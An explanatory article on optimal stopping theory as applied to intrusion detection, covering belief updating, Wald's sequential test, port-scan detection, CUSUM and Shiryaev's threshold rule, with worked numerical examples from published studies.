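# Optimal stopping as a model of intrusion detection and attack timing

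## What is an optimal stopping problem, and how does responding to an intrusion become one?

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory concerned with choosing when to act on information that arrives step by step. Someone selling a house receives one offer a day and must accept it or pay for another day of waiting. Someone monitoring a production line must decide when a run of odd readings justifies halting it. In such problems, the decision maker has seen the past, knows only probabilities about the future, and can lose by acting too early or too late.

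In network security, the same mathematics describes a defender who reads noisy alerts and must decide when to respond to a possible intrusion. It also describes an attacker deciding when to start, wait or quit.

Optimal stopping theory began in statistics during the Second World War. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that determines after each observation whether to take another. Ferguson (2007), in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, credits Snell's *Applications of martingale system theorems* (1952) with extending the theory from statistics to stopping problems in general, where the observations need not bear on any hypothesis. Interest grew again in the 1960s with papers such as Chow and Robbins's *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications* (1961), and in 1971 Chow, Robbins and David Siegmund collected the results in a book, *Great Expectations*.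 Much later, Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, believed they were the first to use the theory to decide when to block an intruder.

### The defender's dilemma

The setting is an organisation's network of servers, which both clients and an attacker can reach through a public gateway. An intrusion detection system (IDS), software that monitors traffic and logs and emits alerts, gives the defender a partial view of activity on the network. The defender's only response is to block all outside traffic at the gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off service to every client.

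A defender who blocks the gateway when nobody has broken in raises a false alarm and interrupts the service needlessly, but one who waits too long lets the intruder carry on. Hammar and Stadler emulated such a network by running a working replica in containers, where an attacker executed a real command every 30 seconds. The attacker scans the network, guesses passwords, installs backdoors and moves on to further servers, finishing after 22 steps, or eleven minutes.

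Both intruders and harmless activity set off alerts, so a defender who blocks the gateway at the first alert may do so before an intrusion starts. When Hammar and Stadler simulated this rule, it blocked the gateway too early in 80 per cent of the episodes. In their model, an intrusion starts with probability 0.2 in each step. The rule was therefore apparently no better than ignoring alerts and always blocking after one step, which would also be too early 80 per cent of the time.

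Alert counts are useful but unreliable evidence of an intrusion. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, varied the number of clients on a test network and found that the number of alerts closely followed it, so a busy hour can look like an attack. Some attackers also trigger fewer alerts than others. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, measured alerts and login attempts over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about a week. The most skilled of their three attackers did not guess passwords and scanned with pings, which trigger fewer alerts than a port scan. The counts during that attacker's intrusions mostly overlapped with those from ordinary traffic.

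### Stopping times and the Bellman equation

Ferguson defines a stopping problem by a sequence of random observations X₁, X₂, X₃, …, whose joint distribution the decision maker knows, and a reward for stopping after each of them. The reward for stopping after n observations may depend on all n. After each observation, the decision maker either stops and collects the reward or continues, with the aim of maximizing the expected reward. In many problems, the decision maker also gains or loses something at each step of waiting. One can include these amounts in the reward for stopping, as when the house seller subtracts the cost of n days from the nth offer.

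Any stopping rule reacts to random observations, so the time it produces is random. That time is a *stopping time* if, for every n, the first n observations determine whether it equals n. For example, the first step with more than ten severe alerts is a stopping time, but the last quiet step before the intrusion is not, because the defender can identify it only afterwards. The start of the intrusion, which is when the defender would like to act, is also not a stopping time for someone who sees only alerts. Hammar and Stadler use it only to compute an upper bound on the defender's reward, by assuming the defender knows when the intrusion starts.

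The number of possible stopping rules is enormous, and comparing them one by one is hopeless. Hill (2009), in *Knowing When to Stop*, credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with the way round this, dynamic programming, which breaks the problem into single steps. Write V for the value of a situation, meaning the expected reward from that point on under the best possible behaviour. Then

V = max( reward for stopping now, reward for waiting one step + expected V at the next step ).

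This is the Bellman equation. It holds because the only choices in any situation are to stop or to wait, and whoever waits should act optimally afterwards. Stopping now is optimal in situations where the first term is at least as large as the second. These situations make up the *stopping region*, and the rest make up the *continuation region*. Fully solving a stopping problem means determining which situations belong to each region.

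Hill illustrates backward induction with a die game. A player may roll up to three times, may stop after any roll, and wins the number showing when they stop. The method starts with the last possible roll and works backward.

- On the third roll there is no choice left. The expected win is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5.
- On the second roll, going on is worth 3.5, so the player should stop on a 4, 5 or 6. Before the second roll the game is therefore worth (4 + 5 + 6)/6 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25.
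- On the first roll, going on is worth 4.25, so the player should stop only on a 5 or 6. The whole game is worth (5 + 6)/6 + ⅔ × 4.25, or about 4.67.

A 4 is in the continuation region on the first roll but in the stopping region on the second, so a "situation" in this game has to include the number of rolls left. Being able to wait raises the player's average result by about 1.17, from 3.5 when always keeping the first roll to 4.67.

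Unlike rolls of a die, alerts during an intrusion are not independent, because they all come from the same intrusion. Backward induction does not require independence. In another of Hill's examples, a company must buy next week's energy on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and each day's price changes the odds for the next. Monday's price is 100. Tuesday's will be 110 or 90 with equal probability. If it is 110, Wednesday's price will be 115 with probability one third and 100 otherwise, an average of 105. If it is 90, Wednesday's price will be 100 or 85 with equal probability, an average of 92.5. So on Tuesday the company should wait if the price is 110 and buy if it is 90. On Monday, the expected cost of waiting is therefore ½ × 105 + ½ × 90 = 97.5, which is less than 100, so the company should not buy that day.

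The general form of the value in these calculations is the *Snell envelope*, which takes its name from the Snell of 1952. Let Yₙ be the reward for stopping after n observations and N the last step. Set U_N = Y_N, and for every earlier step

Uₙ = max( Yₙ, expected value of Uₙ₊₁ given the first n observations ).

The sequence U is the smallest supermartingale (a sequence that never rises on average from one step to the next) that is never below the reward. The optimal rule is to stop the first time that Uₙ equals Yₙ, because waiting would then gain nothing on average. After a first roll of 4, the envelope is 4.25, which is more than the 4 the player would get by stopping, so the player rolls again.

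### A state that the defender cannot see

Unlike the player of the die game, the defender can't see everything that matters, so the model needs a hidden state. In Hammar and Stadler's version, the state is 0 when there is no intrusion and 1 during one. Every episode begins in state 0. At each step an intrusion starts with probability p, and it continues until the defender stops it or the attacker finishes. Hammar and Stadler set p to 0.2 in their 2021 paper, so an intrusion starts at the fifth step on average. In 2022 they lowered it to 0.01, which makes the average wait 100 steps, or 50 minutes with 30-second steps. Both values of p are experimental settings, not measured attack rates.

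At each step, the defender sees how many severe alerts, less severe warnings, and login attempts occurred. The probabilities of these counts depend on the state. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential decisions in which the decision maker must infer the true state from observations. Hammar traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström.

In the 2021 model, the defender gains 100 for blocking the gateway during an intrusion and loses 100 for blocking it without one. Each step of waiting earns 10 for keeping the service up, but loses 100 if an intruder is inside. The defender cannot tell which of these amounts applies. Ferguson gives the standard remedy, which is to replace each unobserved reward with its expected value given the observations so far. To calculate these values, the defender needs only the probability that an intrusion is under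 way given those observations, called the *belief* and written b. The expected reward is then 100b − 100(1 − b) = 200b − 100 for blocking the gateway and 10 − 100b for waiting one step, not counting later rewards.

### Updating the belief

The belief changes in two moves per step. The first accounts for the passage of time. Either an intrusion was already under way, with probability b, or there was none and one has just started, with probability (1 − b)p. Before looking at the new alerts, the defender should therefore move from b to

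b + (1 − b)p.

The second move takes in the new observation o, by Bayes' rule. Call the result of the first move c. Write f₁(o) for the probability of the observation during an intrusion and f₀(o) for its probability without one. The new belief is

c f₁(o) / [ c f₁(o) + (1 − c) f₀(o) ],

and the probability of no intrusion is (1 − c) f₀(o) over the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

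new odds = c/(1 − c) × f₁(o)/f₀(o).

The odds are the probability of an intrusion divided by the probability of none, so a belief of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The *likelihood ratio* f₁(o)/f₀(o) is how many times as probable the observation is during an intrusion as without one. The observation raises the odds if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

In this example, p = 0.01 and the defender starts certain that the network is clean. The defender then makes four observations in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

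| Step | Belief before | After the first move | Odds | Odds × 5 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.306 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.242 | 0.319 | 1.594 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.618 | 1.620 | 8.100 | 0.890 |

One suspicious observation leaves the belief below 5 per cent. The observation is five times more likely during an intrusion, but intrusions are so rare that a harmless cause remains far more likely. Further suspicious observations raise the belief to about 0.23, then 0.61, then 0.89. If the model is right, roughly 11 in 100 cases with a belief of 0.89 contain no intruder.

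Evidence can also lower the belief. A fifth observation with a ratio of one fifth would reduce it from 0.89 to about 0.62. Observations with a ratio of exactly 1 carry no information, but the first move still applies, so after 100 of them the belief would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Silence from a broken sensor has a ratio of 1. In a working system, a quiet step is evidence of safety, so its ratio is below 1.

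Hammar gives an example, also with p = 0.01, that shows what such ratios might mean in alerts. The number of alerts in each step follows a beta-binomial distribution, which covers whole numbers from 0 to a fixed maximum, here 10. Its parameters are 0.7 and 3 without an intrusion, for an average of about 1.9 alerts, and 1 and 0.7 during one, for an average of about 5.9. The ratios calculated from these distributions are about 0.33 for one alert, 1.03 for four, 4.1 for seven and 7.9 for eight. The ratio of 5 in the table falls between those for seven and eight alerts. With one alert in every step, the belief would settle near 0.005, where each reading lowers it by as much as the passage of time raises it.

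### Why one number is enough

The defender can base each decision on the belief b instead of the full history of alerts. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the defender knows b, the rest of the history cannot improve the decision. Tabulating a decision for every history would be impossible, because with ten possible readings per step there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or ten minutes of monitoring.

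Two defenders with the same belief should act alike, even if they have seen different alerts. Each update uses only the old belief and the new observation, so a defender can compute later beliefs without keeping earlier alerts. The future also depends on the past only through the present state. If an intrusion is under way, future alerts and losses follow the same probabilities whether it began two steps ago or ten. If there is none, the chance that one starts in the next step is p, however long the system has been free of intrusions. Past alerts therefore help predict the future only through the belief, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way now. In the example above, three suspicious observations lead to a belief of 0.614, and four suspicious observations and a reassuring one lead to 0.621, so the two decision problems are nearly the same.

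The second part rests on assumptions that real alerts do not always satisfy. An attacker who scans first and exploits later produces different alerts at different stages. Hammar and Stadler estimated separate alert distributions for these stages when they built their 2021 simulation, although their equations use only two states, 0 and 1. A busy hour of client traffic can also raise the counts for many steps together. The update then treats each high count as fresh evidence of an intrusion, even though they all have one harmless cause, and four in a row could raise the belief to 0.89 with no intruder present. Adding the attack stage or the client load to the hidden state can fix the corresponding problem, but the belief is then no longer a single number.

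Within the two-state model, the belief takes the place of the visible situation in the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max( 200b − 100, 10 − 100b + Σ P(o | b) V(b′) ),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations o, P(o | b) is the probability of each given the present belief, and b′ is the belief that the update produces from b and o. The figures are the 2021 rewards. At a belief of 0.61 blocking the gateway is worth about 23. Waiting costs about 51 in the coming step, and whether it could still pay depends on the last term, the value of deciding later with more evidence.

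The defender's problem has no fixed last step from which to work backwards, so the usual method is value iteration. It starts with a defender who must stop at once, for whom V(b) = 200b − 100. Putting this V into the right-hand side of the equation gives the value for a defender who may wait up to one step. Putting the result in again gives the value for up to two steps, and the process repeats until the values barely change. The value of the die game rose in the same way, from 3.5 to 4.25 to 4.67.

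Once V has converged, every belief b between 0 and 1 belongs to either the stopping region or the waiting region. The defender should stop at b = 1, where the intruder is certainly inside, and wait at b = 0, where stopping would certainly be a false alarm. Between these endpoints, the Bellman equation alone does not rule out alternating intervals of stopping and waiting. Showing that a single point separates the two regions requires a proof based on the shape of V.

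## How do sequential tests decide when to raise an alarm?

To use the Bellman equation, a defender has to know p, the chance that an intrusion starts in the next step, and assign a number to every gain and loss. Few real defenders can do this. For the older sequential tests, the defender only has to know how alerts behave with and without an intrusion and decide how many mistakes to tolerate.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

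Wald designed his test of 1945 to choose between two hypotheses. In network security, these might be that a remote computer is harmless and that it is attacking, where the answer stays the same for as long as the test runs. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. After n observations, the result is

Lₙ = f₁(o₁)/f₀(o₁) × f₁(o₂)/f₀(o₂) × … × f₁(oₙ)/f₀(oₙ).

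The tester also fixes an upper boundary A, which is above 1, and a lower boundary B, which is below 1. The rule after each observation is:

- If Lₙ is at least A, stop and declare an attacker.
- If Lₙ is at most B, stop and declare the computer harmless.
- Otherwise, take another observation.

The belief update contains the same product. If a computer is either under attack throughout or not at all, p is 0, and the odds of an attack after n observations are the starting odds multiplied by Lₙ. Wald's test does not need the starting odds, because its boundaries are calculated from two error rates.

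Write α for the probability of declaring a harmless computer an attacker, and β for the probability of catching a real attacker. Now take every sequence of observations that ends at the upper boundary. Each of these sequences is at least A times as probable with an attacker as without one. Their probabilities add up to β with an attacker and to α without one, so β ≥ Aα. The same argument at the lower boundary gives 1 − β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald used these limits as the boundaries themselves:

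A = β/α and B = (1 − β)/(1 − α).

For a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 99 per cent detection, A is 99 and B is 1/99. The actual error rates differ a little from the targets because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. But the false-alarm probability is at most 1/A and the probability of a miss is at most B, both 0.0101 here. The formulas for A and B do not contain f₀ or f₁, which affect only how long the test takes.

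Most alarms can be false when attackers are rare. If one computer in 1,000 is an attacker, a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability that a given computer is an attacker to only 9 per cent.

### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs no more observations on average than any other test with equal or lower error rates, including tests that fix the number of observations in advance. This holds whether the computer is harmless or attacking.

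The theorem applies when the observations are independent and follow one of two known distributions throughout. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, covers other cases. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the test is still close to optimal for many kinds of dependent observations when the permitted error rates are very small. The exact optimum is hard to find when there are three or more hypotheses, such as a harmless visitor, a scanner and a password guesser. In 1977 Lorden combined Wald's tests for each pair of hypotheses and showed that the combined test's average number of observations exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as the error rates do.

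Lorden also studied tests that examine data in batches, as when an analyst reads the logs a few times a day. In 1983 he proved that three batches of well-chosen sizes are generally enough to match the average sample size of Wald's test as the error rates go to zero, and that two are enough only in a special symmetric case.

### Catching port scanners

An attacker running a port scan contacts many addresses on a network to find servers worth attacking. The attacker does not know which addresses are in use, so most of these contacts fail, while ordinary visitors usually reach a working server. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) presents a detector based on this difference. The detector, called *threshold random walk*, applies Wald's test to each remote computer, counting only that computer's first contact with each local address.

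If a harmless computer's contacts succeed with probability 0.8 and a scanner's with probability 0.2, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. With an alarm threshold of A = 99, three failures in a row bring the ratio only to 64, but a fourth brings it to 256 and raises the alarm. In general, the detector flags a computer once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it once its successes outnumber its failures by four.

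Wald's method for finding the average length of the test uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each contact by a scanner adds ln 4 with probability 0.8 and subtracts it with probability 0.2, so the average gain is 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83. When the test ends, the sum is about ln 99 = 4.60 with probability 0.99 and about −4.60 with probability 0.01, for an average of 4.50. Dividing 4.50 by 0.83 gives an average length of 5.4 contacts.

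That figure is based on the ratio stopping at exactly 99. Because the ratio has to reach 256, the exact average under these assumptions is 6.6 contacts, and both error rates fall to about 0.4 per cent. A test with a fixed number of contacts would need 13 to keep both error rates within 1 per cent.

The sequential test's advantage over the fixed test depends on the computer fitting one of the two hypotheses. If half of the computer's contacts succeed, the detector needs 16 contacts on average to decide, more than the fixed test. If successes and failures strictly alternate, the detector never decides. Scanners are also harder to recognise on a network where more addresses offer the service they want. When 40 per cent of a scanner's contacts succeed, the average number of contacts needed to decide, by Wald's approximation, rises from 5.4 to 11.8.

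Jung and colleagues tested the detector on day-long connection records from two research laboratories. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) had about 6,000 active machines on 131,836 addresses, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had about 200 on 512. They compared the detector with two existing intrusion detection systems, Bro and Snort. At both sites, Bro flagged a computer after it had tried 20 different addresses. For common services such as web and mail, Bro counted only failed attempts. Snort flagged any computer that contacted five addresses within a minute.

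| Site | Detector | Scanners flagged | Harmless computers flagged | Average contacts before flagging a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBL | Threshold random walk | 780 of 813 | 30 of 2,811 | 4.1 |
| LBL | Bro | 121 of 813 | 0 of 2,811 | 21.4 |
| LBL | Snort | 91 of 813 | 57 of 2,811 | 14.1 |
| ICSI | Threshold random walk | 241 of 243 | 0 of 96 | 4.1 |
| ICSI | Bro | 7 of 243 | 0 of 96 | about 36 |
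| ICSI | Snort | 7 of 243 | 0 of 96 | 6.0 |

The average of 4.1 is close to the minimum of four because almost all contacts by real scanners failed. The false-alarm rate at LBL was 1.1 per cent, near the target. Of the 30 harmless computers flagged, 29 were web crawlers, which do scan sites, and proxies. Fast detection mattered at LBL because the lab used Bro's alarms to block scanners. Attackers typically broke into a local machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

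The detection figures look better than they should because, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had a reliable list of the true scanners. The 813 at LBL consist of 121 that Bro had flagged and 692 "suspects", which the researchers classed as scanners because at least 80 per cent of their contacts had failed. The detector also looks for a high rate of failed contacts, so its success with the suspects partly reflects how they were chosen. It needs at least four contacts to decide, and the table leaves out computers that made fewer. LBL had 54,921 suspects, so nearly 99 per cent of them made too few contacts for the detector to judge. An attacker could exploit this by dividing a scan among many computers.

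Failed contacts are also weaker evidence on a network that keeps changing, since a harmless visitor may try a server that has just gone offline. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examines the method because hosts and services on many networks now appear and disappear.

### A change at an unknown time

Wald's test suits cases where a visitor is either a scanner or harmless from the first contact. But an intrusion into a monitored network starts partway through the observations, and the evidence from before it delays detection. With the alert distributions from Hammar's example, the logarithm of the running ratio falls by 0.80 per step on average in normal operation and rises by 1.31 per step during an intrusion. With 30-second steps, the logarithm would be near −2,300 after a day of normal operation. If an intruder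 then broke in, it would take almost 15 hours to climb back to zero.

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, solves this by discarding evidence of past safety. E. S. Page introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), for quality control. Write Zₙ for the logarithm of the nth likelihood ratio, ln[f₁(oₙ)/f₀(oₙ)]. Start with W₀ = 0 and update

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ ),

and raise the alarm the first time Wₙ reaches a threshold h.

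The rule follows from not knowing when the intrusion started. For each possible starting step, the sum of the Z values from that step on measures the evidence for an intrusion since then. Wₙ is the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative. The defender does not need to store every sum, because once the largest falls below zero, including the earlier observations would only weaken the case for an intrusion that starts later, so the defender can drop them.

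In this run, the counts come from Hammar's range of 0 to 10 alerts, an intrusion starts at step 4, and the threshold is 9.91.

| Step | Alerts | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.43 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.44 | 6.94 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.34 | 6.60 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.95 | 9.55 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.88 | 10.43 |

The burst of seven alerts at step 2 has no lasting effect, because the next step is quiet and returns W to zero. Step 7, a quiet step during the intrusion, lowers W only slightly. The alarm comes at step 9, after six observations of the intrusion.

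### Lorden's criterion and Moustakides's theorem

The usual measure of a detector's mistakes is the mean time to false alarm, the average time until an alarm if no intrusion ever starts. Detection delay is harder to measure because it depends on when the intrusion starts and what the defender has seen by then. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, no procedure with a given mean time to false alarm has the shortest average delay for every starting time.

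Lorden's answer, in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), was to judge a procedure by its worst case. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the last step before the intrusion. Lorden's criterion is to minimize

the largest value of E[ max(T − ν, 0) | o₁, …, o_ν ], over every ν and every history o₁, …, o_ν,

among all stopping times whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ. The defender chooses γ and needs no probability for the start of the intrusion. In the Bayesian version of A. N. Shiryaev, by contrast, the start has a known probability distribution, like the one that p gives in Hammar and Stadler's model.

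For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero when the intrusion starts, since a higher value would bring the alarm sooner. Its worst-case delay is therefore its average delay when an intrusion is present from the first step. Lorden proved that no procedure does appreciably better when γ is large. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under this criterion for every γ of at least 1, if the defender sets h so that the mean time to false alarm equals γ. His proof, like the theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz, requires independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

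### The logarithmic law for delay

The delay depends on how different the alerts are during an intrusion. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures this as the average of Z during an intrusion:

D = Σ f₁(o) ln[ f₁(o)/f₀(o) ],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average gain of 0.83 per contact in the port-scan example and the average rise of 1.31 per step in Hammar's example are both divergences.

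For large γ, the worst-case delay of the best procedure is approximately

ln γ / D.

Lorden explained why CUSUM achieves this by imagining a new test starting at every step. Each test multiplies the likelihood ratios from its own starting step onward and raises an alarm if the product reaches γ. CUSUM with h = ln γ raises its alarm at the same moment as the earliest of these tests. By Wald's argument at the upper boundary, the probability that a given test ever reaches γ when there is no intrusion is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that the mean time until any of the tests raises the first false alarm is then at least γ. During an intrusion, the sum rises by an average of D per step, so it takes about ln γ / D steps to reach ln γ. Lorden also proved that no other procedure can be substantially faster.

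Suppose a defender with Hammar's alert distributions accepts one false alarm a week on average. A week contains 20,160 steps of 30 seconds, and ln 20,160 is 9.91, the threshold in the table above. With D = 1.31, the delay is about 7.6 steps, or 3.8 minutes. Accepting only one false alarm a year makes false alarms 52 times rarer, raises the threshold to 13.87, and lengthens the delay by a minute and a half, to 10.6 steps, or 5.3 minutes.

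The divergence, D, affects the delay far more. If an attacker causes so few extra alerts that D is 0.05, the delay with one false alarm a week is about 198 steps, or 99 minutes. The attacker in Hammar and Stadler's 2021 emulation finished in eleven.

The law is an approximation, but exact formulas exist for a signal that the defender watches continuously, where the change adds a steady drift to random noise. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use them. With D now the divergence per unit of time, they are

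mean time to false alarm = (eʰ − h − 1)/D,

mean delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/D.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer but lengthens the delay only linearly, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For one false alarm a week and D = 1.31 per step, these formulas give a delay of 7.0 steps, compared with 7.6 from the approximation.

False alarms can still come early when the mean time to a false alarm is a week. W repeatedly restarts from zero, so the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, and the chance of one on the first day is about 13 per cent.

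### CUSUM on network traffic

By 2009, CUSUM was the most widely used technique for detecting changes in network traffic, according to *Detection and localization of change-points in high-dimensional network traffic data* (2009). Most of this work concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it can no longer serve its users.

The main practical obstacle is that defenders rarely know f₁, because they have not yet seen the attack, and often don't know f₀ either. Tartakovsky, Rozovskii and colleagues (2006), in *A Novel Approach to Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks*, replaced Z with a score that needs only averages. The score is the number of packets in a step, minus the usual number, minus an allowance. If the allowance is smaller than the increase an attack causes, the score is negative on average in normal traffic and positive on average during the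 attack, so W tends to rise only during an attack. The method is no longer exactly optimal. They ran one CUSUM for each range of packet sizes and raised the alarm when any of them reached the threshold. They showed that false alarms still become exponentially rarer as h rises and that the delay grows in proportion to h, even for many kinds of correlated traffic.

Tests of the method used a simulated network of 100 nodes. After 120 seconds of normal traffic, an attacker's share rose from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent, either immediately or steadily over a minute. In one run with a steady increase, the alarm came after 35 seconds, when the flood was at just over half its full strength. For sudden attacks, the simulated delays were always longer than the theory predicted, because the theory does not account for how far W jumps past the threshold.

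In their second test, Tartakovsky and colleagues used a recorded flood of connection requests from a 1998 intrusion detection evaluation by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They spread the attack's packets out in time until the attack was no longer visible in a plot of the traffic. At every false-alarm rate, CUSUM raised the alarm at least 200 seconds before two rival methods, one based on a moving average and the other on an adaptive threshold. The comparison probably favours CUSUM, because they tuned it on this data while keeping most of the rivals' settings fixed. The delays also came from a single run.

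A later experiment used a real flood against a chat server at the University of Michigan. Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2012), in *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods*, counted attempted connections in intervals of 20 milliseconds. The average was 1,669 before the attack and 1,888 during it, and the standard deviation rose from 114 to 218. They compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times where CUSUM takes the largest:

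Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(oₙ)/f₀(oₙ), with R₀ = 0.

Moshe Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that this procedure has the shortest average delay if the attack comes in the distant future and the defender restarts the detector after each false alarm. In the experiment, the procedure detected the flood in about 0.14 seconds and CUSUM in about 0.21. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, also found it faster than CUSUM on a fainter attack. Each comparison uses a single recorded attack, which is little evidence for a general ranking.

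Real traffic in the Michigan data also departed from the theory. The researchers set both thresholds for two false alarms per 1,000 intervals but observed about seven, or one every three seconds. They had chosen the thresholds by simulating independent draws from normal traffic, but real traffic comes in bursts, which probably explains much of the excess. The delays were also longer than the logarithmic law suggests. If normal and attack traffic both followed Gaussian distributions with the measured means and standard deviations, D would be about 2.5 per interval and the predicted delay would be two to three intervals, but CUSUM took about ten. The attack traffic did not follow a Gaussian distribution closely, and the flood may have been weaker at the start than its ten-minute average.

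A detector that raises a false alarm every few seconds is useless to a human analyst. Tartakovsky and colleagues intended these alarms only to trigger a slower, more accurate detector, which would analyze the frequency pattern of the traffic and filter out most of them.

### Opponents and responses

In all these tests, the attacker's behaviour is a fixed distribution f₁, but a real attacker can change it. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner can mix its probes with contacts to servers it already knows, and each such contact cancels one failure. An attacker can also forge the addresses of innocent computers so that the defender blocks them. Against CUSUM, the natural strategy is to make D small by resembling normal traffic. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that an attacker who knows γ can make the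 delay grow in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm.

The tests also don't determine how the defender should respond to an alarm. At LBL, the threshold random walk flagged nearly 14,000 computers in one day, most of them probably infected with worms, while Bro flagged 122. The laboratory's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day, so somebody would have had to choose which scanners to block.

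The decision to block depends on what a block costs and how much damage it prevents. Wald's boundaries and the CUSUM threshold reflect these amounts only through the defender's choice of α, β or γ. Two organisations with the same alert distributions and the same γ therefore get the same CUSUM threshold, even if closing the gateway costs one of them a hundred times as much as the other.

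## Why should a defender act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold?

Shiryaev's version of change detection penalizes both false alarms and delay, so the loss from closing the gateway affects when the defender acts. The best rule is to act once the defender's estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed level.

### Shiryaev's problem

In each step, an intrusion starts with probability p, as in the belief update. The defender pays F for a false alarm and C for every step of delay. The aim is to minimize

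F × P(false alarm) + C × E(steps of delay).

At belief b, the expected penalty is F(1 − b) for stopping and Cb for waiting one more step. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same two penalties, with F set to 1, for a signal that the defender watches continuously.

*On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963) shows that, for a fixed probability of a false alarm, the method with the shortest average delay relies on the belief. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) illustrates the threshold rule with random noise whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The change is invisible in a plot of the data, but the belief stays near zero until the change and then climbs, passing the threshold of 0.8 at about step 1,000.

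A defender who cannot assign a penalty to false alarms can limit their probability instead. Suppose that, for some penalty F, the rule with the lowest total loss from false alarms and delay raises a false alarm with probability 5 per cent. Any other rule that keeps within 5 per cent loses no more to false alarms, but its total loss is at least as high, so its average delay cannot be shorter. The rule that minimises total loss for that penalty is therefore also the fastest rule within the limit. *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2020) points out that this argument does not depend on how the observations behave.

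The threshold also makes it easy to keep false alarms within the limit. If the defender stops when the believed probability of an intrusion is b, the alarm is false with probability 1 − b. A threshold of 0.95 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5 per cent, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes. The actual probability is usually lower, because the belief tends to jump past the threshold.

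### Blocking the gateway as a case of Shiryaev's problem

Hammar and Stadler's 2021 model uses rewards, but it has the same form, which we can see by comparing the defender with an ideal one who knows when the intrusion starts and blocks the gateway in that step. The ideal defender receives a reward of 10 for each step of service before the intrusion, and then 100 for stopping it.

Acting one step late leaves the defender 90 worse off than the ideal, because the defender loses 100 to the intruder and gains 10 from the open gateway. A defender who raises a false alarm loses 100 instead of gaining 100, a difference of 200, and also gives up the service that the gateway would have provided until the intrusion. If an intrusion starts with probability p = 0.2 at each step, that service lasts five more steps on average, however long the network has already been clean, so it is worth 50 on average.

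The model is therefore Shiryaev's problem with C = 90 and F = 250. The ideal defender's average reward does not depend on the actual defender's choices, so maximizing the actual defender's reward is the same as minimizing the loss.

In their 2022 paper, Hammar and Stadler allowed several responses and changed the rewards. With a single response, each step of service earns 1, an intrusion subtracts 10 per step, and stopping a real intrusion earns 12.5. A false alarm earns nothing and, because p is now 0.01, forfeits 100 steps of service on average. The same comparison gives C = 9 and F = 12.5 + 100 = 112.5.

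### Why a single threshold is optimal

Hammar and Stadler proved in 2021 that the stopping region, the set of intrusion probabilities at which the defender should act, is a single interval that runs up to 1. The proof uses the shape of V, the best expected reward at each probability.

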